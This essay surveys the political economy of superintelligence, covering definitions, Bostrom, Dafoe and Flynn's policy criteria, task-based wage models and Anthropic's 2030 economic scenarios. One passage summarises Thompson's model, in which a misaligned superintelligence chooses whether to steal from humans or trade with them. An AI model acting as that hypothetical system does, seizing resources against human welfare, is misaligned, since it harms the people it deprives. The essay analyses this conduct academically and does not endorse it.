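# The Political Economy of Superintelligence: Scope, Methods and Research Inside AI Companies

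## What does the political economy of superintelligence study, and is it yet a field?

The political economy of superintelligence is the study of how AI systems far more capable than people would change economies and political institutions, and how those institutions would shape the AI. Economists, political scientists and philosophers contribute to it. They call it by several names, and much of their work is from the past three years.

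Political economy, the older half of this topic, is the study of how economic power and political institutions shape each other, such as why landowners get the tariffs they want, or why some rulers protect property and others seize it. It is an established subject with its own seminars. At the University of Chicago, for example, Harris Public Policy's *Political Economy* workshop hosts research that spans economics and political science.

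Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across almost all intellectual work, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the same range. Both terms describe what a system can do. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave that definition in a 2016 post. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) use it in *The Economics of Transformative AI* and look for ways to measure it. One proposed threshold is growth in output of 30% a year. Another, from the investor Vinod Khosla, is AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal object to Khosla's test because the list of human tasks changes as machines take tasks over, and machines have probably already taken over more than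 80% of what people did in 1800.

Writers do not always distinguish these terms. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of policy proposals, defines transformative AI by its capability, as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans. It also cites work that already counts today's models as AGI, under a definition that requires only the ability to do a wide range of cognitive tasks. Two papers on "transformative AI" may therefore define it differently, and comparing them requires checking both definitions. The difference matters because capability alone does not determine economic effect. AI that is worse than people at many jobs could still transform an economy, while a superintelligence might not if it were never used outside the laboratory.

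### An example: a tax on AI profits

If AI companies in one country earned $1 trillion a year in profit and the government taxed it at 30%, the treasury would collect $300 billion a year.

Economists ask which tax raises a given amount of money at the least cost. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood address a version of this question in a chapter for a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of economists. In the introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe the chapter's two stages: a shift from taxes on labour to taxes on consumption, and later a direct tax on autonomous AI systems. The best rate for the AI tax depends on how patient people are, not on how productive the AI is. Economists who derive such formulas usually assume that a government will adopt the rate and keep it.

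The companies that pay the tax may try to lower it. A cut from 30% to 20% is worth $100 billion a year to them, so they would gain by spending anything up to that sum to get it. A political scientist can trace who funds the campaign, which legislators need the money and whether voters notice, but it takes economics to work out how much the cut is worth. If AI profits grow tenfold, the same cut is worth $1 trillion a year. If the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers rather than owners of capital) has fallen in the meantime, the people most likely to defend the tax have fewer resources to do it. Market structure also matters, because ten companies of equal size would each prefer the other nine to pay for the lobbying, while a single dominant company doesn't have this problem.

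So the tax that looks best on paper may not last. A lower rate passed early, while the companies paying it are still small, could raise more over time than a higher rate passed late. Paying voters directly from the revenue would also give them a reason to defend the tax. A tax model without lobbyists leaves out these effects, and so does a study of lobbying that takes profits as given.

### Two directions of influence

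As in the tax example, influence goes in both directions across the subject. It covers how AI affects wages, ownership, states and elections, and how companies, states and interest groups affect the way AI gets built and released.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe several ways AI could affect society. Wage income is spread more evenly than income from capital, so machines that replace labour would tend to concentrate income. Automated policing and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or even from a wider elite. If some digital minds could vote, anyone able to copy them could create more voters. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let people buy voting power by paying for copies. In the NBER volume, Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue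 that AI could make central decision-making more efficient than markets. If so, Agrawal and his co-editors write, who controls AI "becomes the central question of political economy".

Competition can affect how AI is developed and governed. Developers racing to be first have reason to cut safety research and refuse delays for testing, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, and countries that protect the interests of digital workers could lose business to countries that do not. Leicht suggests in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, an essay on how politics might disrupt rapid AI progress, that an imminent conflict could also divert government attention and scarce energy from long-term AI projects to immediate military needs.

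The two directions influence each other. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint that has not been peer reviewed, links the computing needs of today's AI to a greater concentration of capital. Concentrated capital also pays for lobbying over the rules on the next generation of systems.

### Origins, and a first set of policy criteria

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote the first version of their paper, once titled "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI", in 2016 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They assume that superintelligence arrives this century, without arguing that it is likely, and ask what should then change in public policy. They use "governance" to cover companies, investors and non-governmental organisations as well as states.

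Their method is meant to be useful to people who disagree about politics. Let *X* be the weight a person gives today to some goal, such as economic equality, and let *Y* be the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence. The claim then has the form "whatever your *X*, under *Y* you should move to a new weight *f*(*X*)". They call this a "vector field" because it gives a direction of change from each starting point rather than a single destination. The method works only if *f* follows some pattern across ideologies. Otherwise *f* would be just a lookup table, with a separate entry for each ideology. They think there is a pattern and derive twelve criteria from it.

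| Heading | Special circumstance | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | A very high ceiling on growth | Expeditious progress: reach safe superintelligence, and spread its benefits soon |
| Efficiency | A serious risk of destruction by AI | AI safety: techniques that work without excessive cost or delay, and a cautious launch |
| Efficiency | Possible catastrophic failures of global coordination | Conditional stabilisation: drastic measures in time, if catastrophe would otherwise follow |
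| Efficiency | Fast, disruptive change | Non-turbulence: political systems keep order and adapt |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it | Universal benefit: everyone gets a share of the gains |
| Allocation | Enormous wealth | Epsilon-magnanimity: a tiny share of resources goes to aims that few people oppose |
| Allocation | A reshuffle of wealth and power with unknown winners | Continuity: enough stability for trade and insurance, and no needless concentration |
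| Population | Digital minds that may have interests of their own | Prevention of "mind crime", the mistreatment of such minds |
| Population | Minds that copy themselves quickly | A coordinated policy on the creation of new minds |
| Process | New, deep and technical problems | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding |
| Process | A very fast pace of events | Speed and decisiveness, or the power to slow events down |
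| Process | Old norms that stop working | Adaptability of rules and laws |

The argument about epsilon-magnanimity shows the method at its best. For 5% of world output to give each of 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on the measure, or roughly six doublings. Somebody who opposes a basic income today because it would cost too much would have far less reason to oppose it then. At that level of wealth, it matters mainly that whoever holds the resources is at least slightly generous, and much less how generous they are. The argument is weaker where it assumes that the rich have no rival use for the last few per cent, since two states in an arms race might well have one.

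Some of the criteria can also conflict. Conditional stabilisation might require worldwide surveillance or a single global authority, while the continuity criterion counts against concentrated power, and Bostrom and colleagues give no weights for trading one against the other. They also don't explain why a government or company would adopt the criteria, though they say that concrete proposals would have to fit the capacities and political constraints of particular actors. Much of the later work is about those constraints.

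Work on the political economy of superintelligence developed slowly. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Pueyo (2019) complained that researchers had so far framed the risks of superintelligence as a technical challenge and not a political one. Pueyo imagined superintelligence emerging under neoliberal economic policy and concluded that even economic elites would not be safe, since machines would outperform them in their own functions. The NBER's first volume on AI, published the same year, dealt mainly with narrow systems that do one kind of task.

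Work in this area picked up in 2024. A workshop at Asilomar in California that March contributed to the draft agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, who then organised the NBER conference of September 2025 that produced sixteen papers. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a parallel series, the *Digitalist Papers*, which covered politics and economics in separate volumes. The first, in September 2024, had twelve essays on AI and American democracy, and the second, in December 2025, had 21 on the economics of transformative AI. Other writers have tried to combine the two subjects. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers the problem of who controls the AI's owners alongside the technical problem of controlling the AI.

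### What the different labels cover

The exact phrase "political economy of superintelligence" is rare in print. One web search and one search of the preprint server arXiv found no work that uses it, though neither search was exhaustive. The closest title is *Political economy of superhuman AI*, a short game theory note by Ismail (2022). Ismail proves that, under three assumptions, superhuman AI cannot exist: "freedom of the mind", open access to the AI, and a rational human who competes against it. He concludes that governments should regulate the digital cloning of brains and keep AI research widely accessible. Other works have similar titles but different subjects. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* critiques talk about superintelligence, and Hall's *Building Political Superintelligence* uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that would improve government.

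"Economics of transformative AI" is the most established label. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) summarizes the main topics of work under that label as growth, concentration and distribution. This work includes little about politics. The research agenda includes the question of how AI might shift political power, but none of the sixteen NBER chapters, as the editors describe them, is about voters, parties or lobbyists. The volume also contains no policy recommendations, because NBER guidelines prohibit them.

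"AGI economics" covers much the same models and ties them to one threshold, the point at which machines match people. Pascual Restrepo's NBER chapter on labour markets under AGI is an example. The term barely covers systems far beyond that threshold or the political fights on the way to it.

"Post-AGI" work studies what happens after AGI has been built. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* announces a December 2025 meeting and asks how people can stay involved in government when machines do the work better. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announces a follow-up in May 2026, with political economy as a named theme. *Post-AGI Economies* considers how to judge welfare if some AI systems also have moral status, a question economists seldom raise. Because this work starts after AGI, it overlooks the builders, although who builds the systems,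 and under what pressure, may determine which post-AGI world arrives.

AI governance deals with rules, standards and the bodies that enforce them. A teacher at Davidson College writes on a course page that the standard AI governance course is too focused on policy, with "not enough political economy". This is one teacher's opinion of other courses, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn define the term more broadly. Still, readers can learn little from a rule's text about who wanted it and who can get it repealed.

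Another tradition studies the political economy of present-day AI, including chips, energy, data, labour and industrial policy. Examples are a 2026 summer school at King's College London on global value chains and management by algorithm, and political scientist Henry Farrell's draft syllabus, *The Political Economy of AI*, which devotes one of its fourteen weeks to AGI. Researchers in this tradition know the most about the companies but the least about superintelligence.

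### Is it a field?

A field normally has shared questions and methods, journals, courses, research posts, and disputes that evidence can settle. By that standard, the political economy of superintelligence is a research programme rather than a field, and its development is uneven, strongest in its shared questions.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges". Three are familiar topics in economics: growth, innovation and income distribution. The others are who holds decision-making power, how countries compete economically, how information spreads, how dangerous AI systems are, whether people live well, and how the world moves from the present economy to the new one. Several match the concerns of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, who approached the subject from philosophy and policy. This overlap is some evidence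 of a common core. But the agreement among economists is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same few people keep leading these projects. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal also edited the NBER volume and were among the five editors of the second *Digitalist Papers*. Farrell's syllabus comes from outside that circle and organises the subject quite differently, by AI's inputs, its outputs and the conflicts over it.

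Most of the methods are borrowed. Economists contribute models of growth and automation, and the 2024 agenda adds new indicators, task-level assessments and simulations with AI agents. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) even borrows models of predatory rulers, putting a superintelligence in the ruler's place.

In Thompson's model, a superintelligence wants zinc that humans own and cares nothing for their welfare. It can buy the zinc or steal it. It gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from theft that is punished. Humans respond after it acts, and they punish theft only if doing so leaves them better off than letting the theft stand. When it does, the threat is credible and the superintelligence buys. Thompson then removes human advantages one at a time. If humans cannot punish but can flee to a rival AI, the local one steals less to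 avoid losing them. If they cannot flee either, a patient AI still leaves them enough to go on producing, much as a secure autocrat taxes a province without ruining it. If the AI has no long-term stake in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays in advance. The worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish nor flee and the AI is short-sighted.

This improves on the assumption that a powerful, misaligned system must destroy everyone, but it depends on human output being worth having. If machines do every valuable task better, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* supposes, the AI might gain more by taking the land and the zinc and producing everything itself. Thompson's autocrat would then have much less reason for restraint. Thompson also remarks that economists have written little about existential risk from AI, so there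 are few models to test his against.

Researchers publish this work in whatever outlets they already use. The 2016 Oxford paper appeared in a collection on the ethics of AI, the 2025 agenda was an NBER working paper before it appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, and much other work circulates as preprints and blog posts. None of these outlets is devoted to the subject, so peer review is patchy.

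There are courses on the political economy of present-day AI. Farrell designed his syllabus for master's students in international policy, and when he posted it, he knew of no earlier one. The Davidson course draws heavily on it. Both courses treat superintelligence as a peripheral topic.

Academics who study these questions work in departments of older disciplines. Thompson is in an economics department, Ismail in political economy and Pueyo in ecology. AI companies also employ researchers on these questions, and the draft programme for the December 2025 workshop listed speakers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside academics.

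Evidence could already settle some disputes about how companies and states shape AI, since lobbying, investment and release decisions all leave records. Claims about what superintelligence would do to wages or governments are harder to test. Brynjolfsson opened the NBER conference by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that a technology like a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists. The latter phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and means millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people, each working 10 to 100 times faster. Such an exercise produces scenario models, which show what follows from stated assumptions but not which assumptions are likely. Present-day data cannot refute these models outright.

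Researchers can, however, test the assumptions one by one against data. The political science preprint finds that current models of which occupations are vulnerable to AI differ widely in their forecasts, and employment records will eventually show which were least accurate. Official statistics may be inadequate for some of these tests. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue in the NBER volume that measures of national output miss free digital services and improvements in quality, so a flat growth figure would not prove that AI had changed little.

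*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda in a neighbouring area, covers how AI systems behave and how people behave around them. It states what would count as progress on each of its themes, so that researchers from one discipline can judge results from another. Economists who predict a collapse in the labour share could usefully do the same by stating in advance how large a fall their model requires, and over how many years.

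## What do economic models say about wages, growth and ownership when machines can do most work?

Most economic models of advanced AI predict that output will rise. They differ on how much it will rise and how the gain will be split between workers and owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and computing power). In these models, wages depend most on how easily machines can replace workers and how quickly the economy can build more machines.

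### The task-based model

Economists usually study automation with a task-based model, which treats each job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse charts vital signs, orders supplies, draws blood and bathes patients. In an example from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page for general readers, AI might take over the charting and ordering but not the bathing. The nurse's job would then change without disappearing.

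The model starts with the tasks an economy needs and the share of spending that goes to each. For every task, firms compare the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine. A worker who earns $40 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour costs $20 a contract, so the firm will switch to software once it costs less than $20 a contract. New technology can make the worker faster, which economists call augmentation, or let a machine do the task alone, which they call automation. Wages and the rental price of machines then adjust until supply matches demand for both workers and machines. In this model, the labour share, meaning the share of income paid to workers, equals the share of spending that goes to tasks people still perform.

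Automation pushes wages both down and up. Machines take over some tasks, which reduces demand for workers, but they also make production cheaper, so people can afford more of everything, including things that still need workers. New tasks may also appear, such as checking a care plan that an AI has drafted. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed much of this theory. They estimate that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were only about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017.

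### How easily machines replace workers

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise relative to the price of machines. If a 1% rise leads firms to use 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Machines mostly replace workers when the elasticity is above one and mostly complement them when it is below one.

A standard formula shows how much this matters:

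Y = (0.4K^r + 0.6L^r)^(1/r)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. The elasticity is 1/(1 − *r*). If *K* and *L* both start at 1, output is 1, the wage is 0.60 and the labour share is 60%, close to the American figure. Now suppose capital grows to 10 while labour stays at 1.

| | Start | Elasticity 2 (*r* = 0.5) | Elasticity 0.5 (*r* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 3.48 | 1.56 |
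| Wage | 0.60 | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| Labour share | 60% | 32% | 94% |
| Total income of capital owners | 0.40 | 2.36 | 0.10 |

With an elasticity of 2, the formula uses the square root of 10, which is about 3.16, so the bracket comes to 0.4 × 3.16 + 0.6, or about 1.86. Squaring it gives output of about 3.48. Labour's share is 0.6 out of 1.86, or about 32%, which gives a wage of about 1.12. Labour's share has fallen from 60%, but output has grown enough that the wage almost doubles from 0.6, so a falling labour share doesn't by itself mean falling wages.

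With an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times as many machines for the same number of workers, workers receive nearly all the income, and capital owners earn about a quarter of what they earned before. Output grows by only 56%, and even unlimited capital could not raise it above 1.67 times its original level. The shortage of workers limits growth and makes their labor more valuable.

### Why automation can lower the wage itself

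The wage rises in both examples because extra machines do the same jobs as before and give each worker more to work with. Automating a task, by contrast, changes which tasks need workers.

A simple model economy has many equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of one between them. It has one unit of labour and one unit of capital (machines), which are equally productive at any task both can do. Machines can initially do 40% of the tasks. Each of those tasks gets 1/0.4 = 2.5 units of capital, and each remaining task gets 1/0.6 = 1.67 units of labour. Output is 2.5^0.4 × 1.67^0.6, or 1.96. Workers receive 60% of it, so the wage is 1.18, and a unit of capital rents for 0.78.

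Then engineers learn to automate another 10% of tasks. Firms adopt the technology because a machine at 0.78 is cheaper than a worker at 1.18. The same workers now crowd into half of the tasks, and the same machines do the other half. Output rises by 2%, to 2.00, but the wage falls by 15%, to 1.00.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation because the machines are good enough to replace workers but don't make the economy much richer. The wage can recover if capital grows. It returns to 1.18 with 38% more machines and rises further with more than that. In standard models where investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, as they might in the long run, new technology can't lower the average wage. The wage forecast for the next few years therefore depends heavily on how fast firms can build data centres and other equipment.

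### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Anton Korinek, Charles I. Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory give the most detailed recent application of these ideas in a working paper that Anthropic's research institute issued in September 2026. They model the American economy to the start of 2030 and divide workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, with 62.4% of employment) and all others. In their model, AI affects only cognitive tasks. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5, so tasks that AI can't do act as bottlenecks.

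Five inputs describe AI. The first, *m*, is the share of human work that AI can affect, weighted by pay. Diffusion, *d*, is the share of that work in which people or firms actually use AI. The gain, *a*, is the productivity improvement each time they use it. The automation share, *ψ*, is the fraction of AI use that replaces a worker instead of assisting one. The reinstatement ratio, *ρ*, is the number of new human tasks created per automated task. Other inputs determine how quickly displaced workers find other jobs.

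| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (*m* × *d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per use (*a*, in logarithms) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers (*ψ*) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task (*ρ*) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
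| Effectiveness of job search outside a worker's own group (*μ*) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A logarithmic gain of 0.30 means about 35% more output per use, and a gain of 0.80 means output per use more than doubles. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, *m* = 14% and *d* = 10%. The estimate of *m* comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and the estimate of *d* draws on a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms reported using AI in late 2025. The 2030 values are assumptions.

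For small changes, the increase in productivity is roughly

0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

where 0.6 is the initial labour share. The substantial scenario gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. The change in the average wage is roughly

*m* × *d* × *a* − (2/3) × (% change in the rental price of capital)

If the rental price of machines did not change, the wage would rise by about 5.5%. But firms need more machines to do the newly automated work, which raises the rental price by 4.6%. Capital owners receive much of the gain, and the wage ends up only about 2% higher than it would be without AI.

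When a machine takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task goes to capital, even if the switch saves little money. To a first approximation, the labour share therefore falls by (1 − *ρ*) × *ψ* × *m* × *d*, with smaller adjustments for changing prices. The size of the saving determines how much richer the economy gets, but it has much less effect on how many tasks workers lose.

To model unemployment, Korinek and colleagues add a job market in which displaced workers take time to move. Wages in cognitive jobs close only half the gap to their new market level each year, and firms lay off workers they don't want at the current wage. Those workers can look for jobs outside their own group, as when a software engineer applies to be an electrician, but in the extreme scenario this search is less than a quarter as effective as in normal times.

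| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
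| Capital income, compared with no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice, since its extra output amounts to ten months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than the 4.7% it reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, and the labour share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980, but unemployment stays within its normal historical range.

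The extreme scenario has no precedent. GDP is a third larger than it would be without AI, but total labour income is almost unchanged because labour's share of GDP falls from 60% to 45%. Capital owners receive almost all of the gain. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31% lower, while electricians, carers and builders gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI.

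### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Some of these figures depend heavily on less visible inputs. In the baseline, a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 3%, which is more than historical saving rates would deliver in five years. Korinek and colleagues justify this by pointing out that AI mainly needs computing equipment, which investors worldwide can finance and firms can build within a year or two. If capital increases by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2% lower than without AI, instead of 9.7% higher. In the substantial scenario, it is 1.6% lower. The finding that average wages rise in every scenario is therefore much less secure than the finding that output rises.

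The split between lower pay and lost jobs is also uncertain. If wages in the extreme scenario adjusted instantly, cognitive workers would take a 42% pay cut and only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If wages were very rigid, their pay would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of them would be unemployed. The baseline lies between these cases, and economists have no agreed estimate of where it should be.

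The three scenarios also pair faster progress with more severe disruption, so the worst case for workers is also the best case for growth. But workers could also do badly when growth is lower. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's capability and adoption with the extreme scenario's automation, slow job search and absence of new tasks, and assume that capital is slow to grow. GDP rises by 7.2%, but labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Compensating the cognitive workers would use up 84% of the economy's gain. This is so-so automation across a whole economy, and it deserves as much attention as the extreme scenario because the government would have far less money to share out.

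The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also leaves out financial crises, catastrophes and political responses. It doesn't account for laid-off workers spending less and so hurting other firms, which means its results can't rule out a recession caused by weak demand. It assumes that all workers in a group earn the same wage, and that anyone who changes group immediately gets the new group's full wage. In practice, displaced workers who change occupation often take large pay cuts.

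Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their three scenarios and think current data can't rule any of them out. Almost all the differences between the scenarios appear after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

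### What the public expects

The polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults five questions for the project in August 2026. The questions covered when AI will match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people will use it, how much time it saves, whether it will replace or assist workers, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation. Opinions varied widely. Of the respondents, 58% expected AI to be able to build and maintain a working software product by 2030 and 39% expected a Nobel-level discovery by then, but 40% thought such a discovery would never happen. About 30% thought AI saved no time even on tasks that suited it.

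Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into inputs and ran the model on them. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of respondents ranged from 3% to 19% on GDP. (Anthropic's web page gives the typical respondent's figure as 10%.)

This is weaker evidence of public opinion than the headline number of respondents suggests. Nobody in the survey forecast GDP or unemployment. The results use only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, and many of the others were excluded because the pollsters asked them about 2027 instead of 2030. Inputs that the survey didn't cover, such as the supply of capital and the number of new tasks, kept the substantial scenario's values, which pulls the results towards that scenario. The method also gives a Nobel-level discovery the same weight as writing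 routine emails. Cognitive workers' median estimate was that AI could take on tasks filling 27% of their own working hours by 2030, but their answers about the eight tasks implied 71%.

### Will adoption and bottlenecks keep the effects small?

Acemoglu is the best-known economist on the cautious side. His 2025 estimate of AI's effect on productivity adds up the cost savings on each task, weighted by the task's share of the economy, and is slightly below the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues use the same rule in their productivity formula, so the gap between his view and the extreme scenario comes mainly from the inputs. The modest values give 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.7%, and the extreme values give 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 14%. The three inputs that differ are each at most three times larger in the extreme scenario, but because they are multiplied together, the result is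 twenty times larger. Better measurements of what AI can do, how much firms use it and how much time it saves would settle much of this dispute.

New technologies have usually spread slowly, which is one reason for caution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* attributes AI's limited economic effect so far to adoption lags and the time firms need to reorganise their work, during which productivity can even fall. The counter-argument is that people have taken up language models unusually fast. Even the extreme scenario assumes slower adoption than that recent pace, although workers trying chatbots does not mean that firms have changed how they operate.

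Another reason is that one badly done task can often spoil a whole job. Economists call this the O-ring theory, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Phil Trammell, of the research group Epoch and Stanford, discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell described a version by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a firm that could automate nine-tenths of a job may choose not to, because the machine would do that work worse than the person and spoil the result. A company that hires a lawyer, for example, is partly paying for certainty, which an AI that is usually right doesn't provide.

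Partial automation can increase hiring. If AI does nine of a worker's ten tasks, the worker can concentrate on the tenth and produce much more, which lowers prices. Imas pointed out that employment then depends on how much more customers buy at the lower price. People may want far more software if it becomes cheaper. Food mostly did not follow this pattern when it became cheaper, because people can only eat so much, and farming now employs a small part of the workforce.

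Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5, which means that when a task becomes cheaper, demand for it grows only half as much as it would need to keep everyone busy. Even AI that assists workers therefore reduces the number of workers needed. Published estimates of this elasticity range from below one to above one, and a value above one would mean greater demand for the assisted workers. According to Anthropic, some outside economists who read a draft questioned whether the exposed occupations will shrink at all. Acemoglu was one of the readers, but the company does not say who made which criticism.

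Patel replied that the O-ring argument could eventually work against people, because once firms design whole production processes around AI systems that work thousands of times faster, the human becomes the unreliable component. Trammell agreed. He also expected licensing rules and the preference for human judges and legislators to be temporary, because institutions run by AI would outcompete those run by people. That last claim is speculative, since states rarely disappear merely because a rival has more efficient courts. But the general point that these protections may be temporary is sound, and evidence that bottlenecks protect jobs today is a poor guide to a period when AI can do the remaining tasks too.

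If human work is the bottleneck that slows growth, the people who do it should be scarce and well paid, which sceptics of rapid growth don't always mention. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, growth was poor and workers did very well. Slow growth combined with falling wages needs a different explanation, such as so-so automation.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

Growth could be far faster than in any of the three scenarios if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Korinek and colleagues describe research with an equation from Jones's earlier work:

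growth rate of ideas = *ν* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(*φ* − 1)

*A* is the stock of ideas, *R* is research effort, and *ν*, *λ* and *φ* are constants. Because *φ* is less than one, each discovery makes the next one harder to find. They estimate that a permanent 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by only 0.35%.

The effect by 2030 is tiny. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP in any given year, so in the extreme scenario it rises by about a third along with the economy. This would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%, but only 0.6% arrives by 2030, because discoveries take decades to accumulate. The need for physical work, such as running experiments, also slows research.

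These results can't show whether AI speeds up its own improvement, because the model leaves out that feedback. In the model, new ideas make workers more productive but don't improve AI. AI improves along a path that Korinek and colleagues assume for *a*, and they note that *a* in effect already includes gains from self-improving AI. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement, so the scenario assumes it and can't be evidence for it.

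In the same equation, suppose AI systems do all the research, and that research effort grows in proportion to the stock of ideas, because better ideas mean better AI researchers. The growth rate then depends on *A*^(*λ* + *φ* − 1). Growth keeps accelerating if *λ*/(1 − *φ*) is greater than one, because each advance makes the next come sooner, and slows if it is less than one. The economy-wide estimate of this ratio is 0.35, well below one. However, that estimate comes from human research across the whole economy, and progress could be easier in AI software. This simple version also ignores the research effort that a growing stock of computers would add.

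Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, and more than one of their reviewers thought it might be too low. In a separate 2026 model that Korinek co-wrote with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, research does produce explosive growth. The results differ because the models are based on different assumptions about what research can automate and how soon. The small 2030 figure is good evidence that ordinary science won't transform GDP in four years, but it isn't evidence about AI laboratories.

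### What would stay scarce?

Once machines can do every task, wages depend on whether people still want something that only other people can provide. Imas thinks they may, and told Patel that some goods belong to a "relational sector", in which a human's involvement is part of what the customer pays for. He was thinking more of jobs like a doctor's than of ballet. A doctor might leave the paperwork and most of the diagnosis to machines but still tell the patient the news, and would keep a job if patients will pay extra for that.

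In an experiment, Imas and his colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, people paid much more if a human had made it. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while the price of the AI-made print was the same as when there was one. This suggests that buyers valued a connection with the artist and treated the AI print as a commodity even when it was unique. The experiment covered only one product, and it doesn't show how much of their income people would spend on human-made goods if they were ten times richer. Imas accepts these limits and has called for much more data on what customers would pay to keep a human involved.

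History partly supports his view. In the 1820s the economist David Ricardo feared that machines would leave workers unemployed. Most of the jobs he knew disappeared, but people spent their savings on services and new jobs replaced the old ones. Trammell objected that none of those machines did all the work. Even in American computer manufacturing, capital earns only about half of the income once the whole supply chain is included, because people still design, mine, ship and repair things. AI could produce the first goods that need no human labour at any stage.

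Even that would not determine the labour share. If people quickly get enough of the fully automated goods, the price of those goods falls faster than their quantity grows, and spending moves to whatever still needs humans. In computing, for example, the number of transistors has grown enormously, but the share of the economy spent on them has declined. Trammell nevertheless expects capital's share to rise, because machines will also create new things to buy. He imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago who assumed that rich people would eventually have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, people found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

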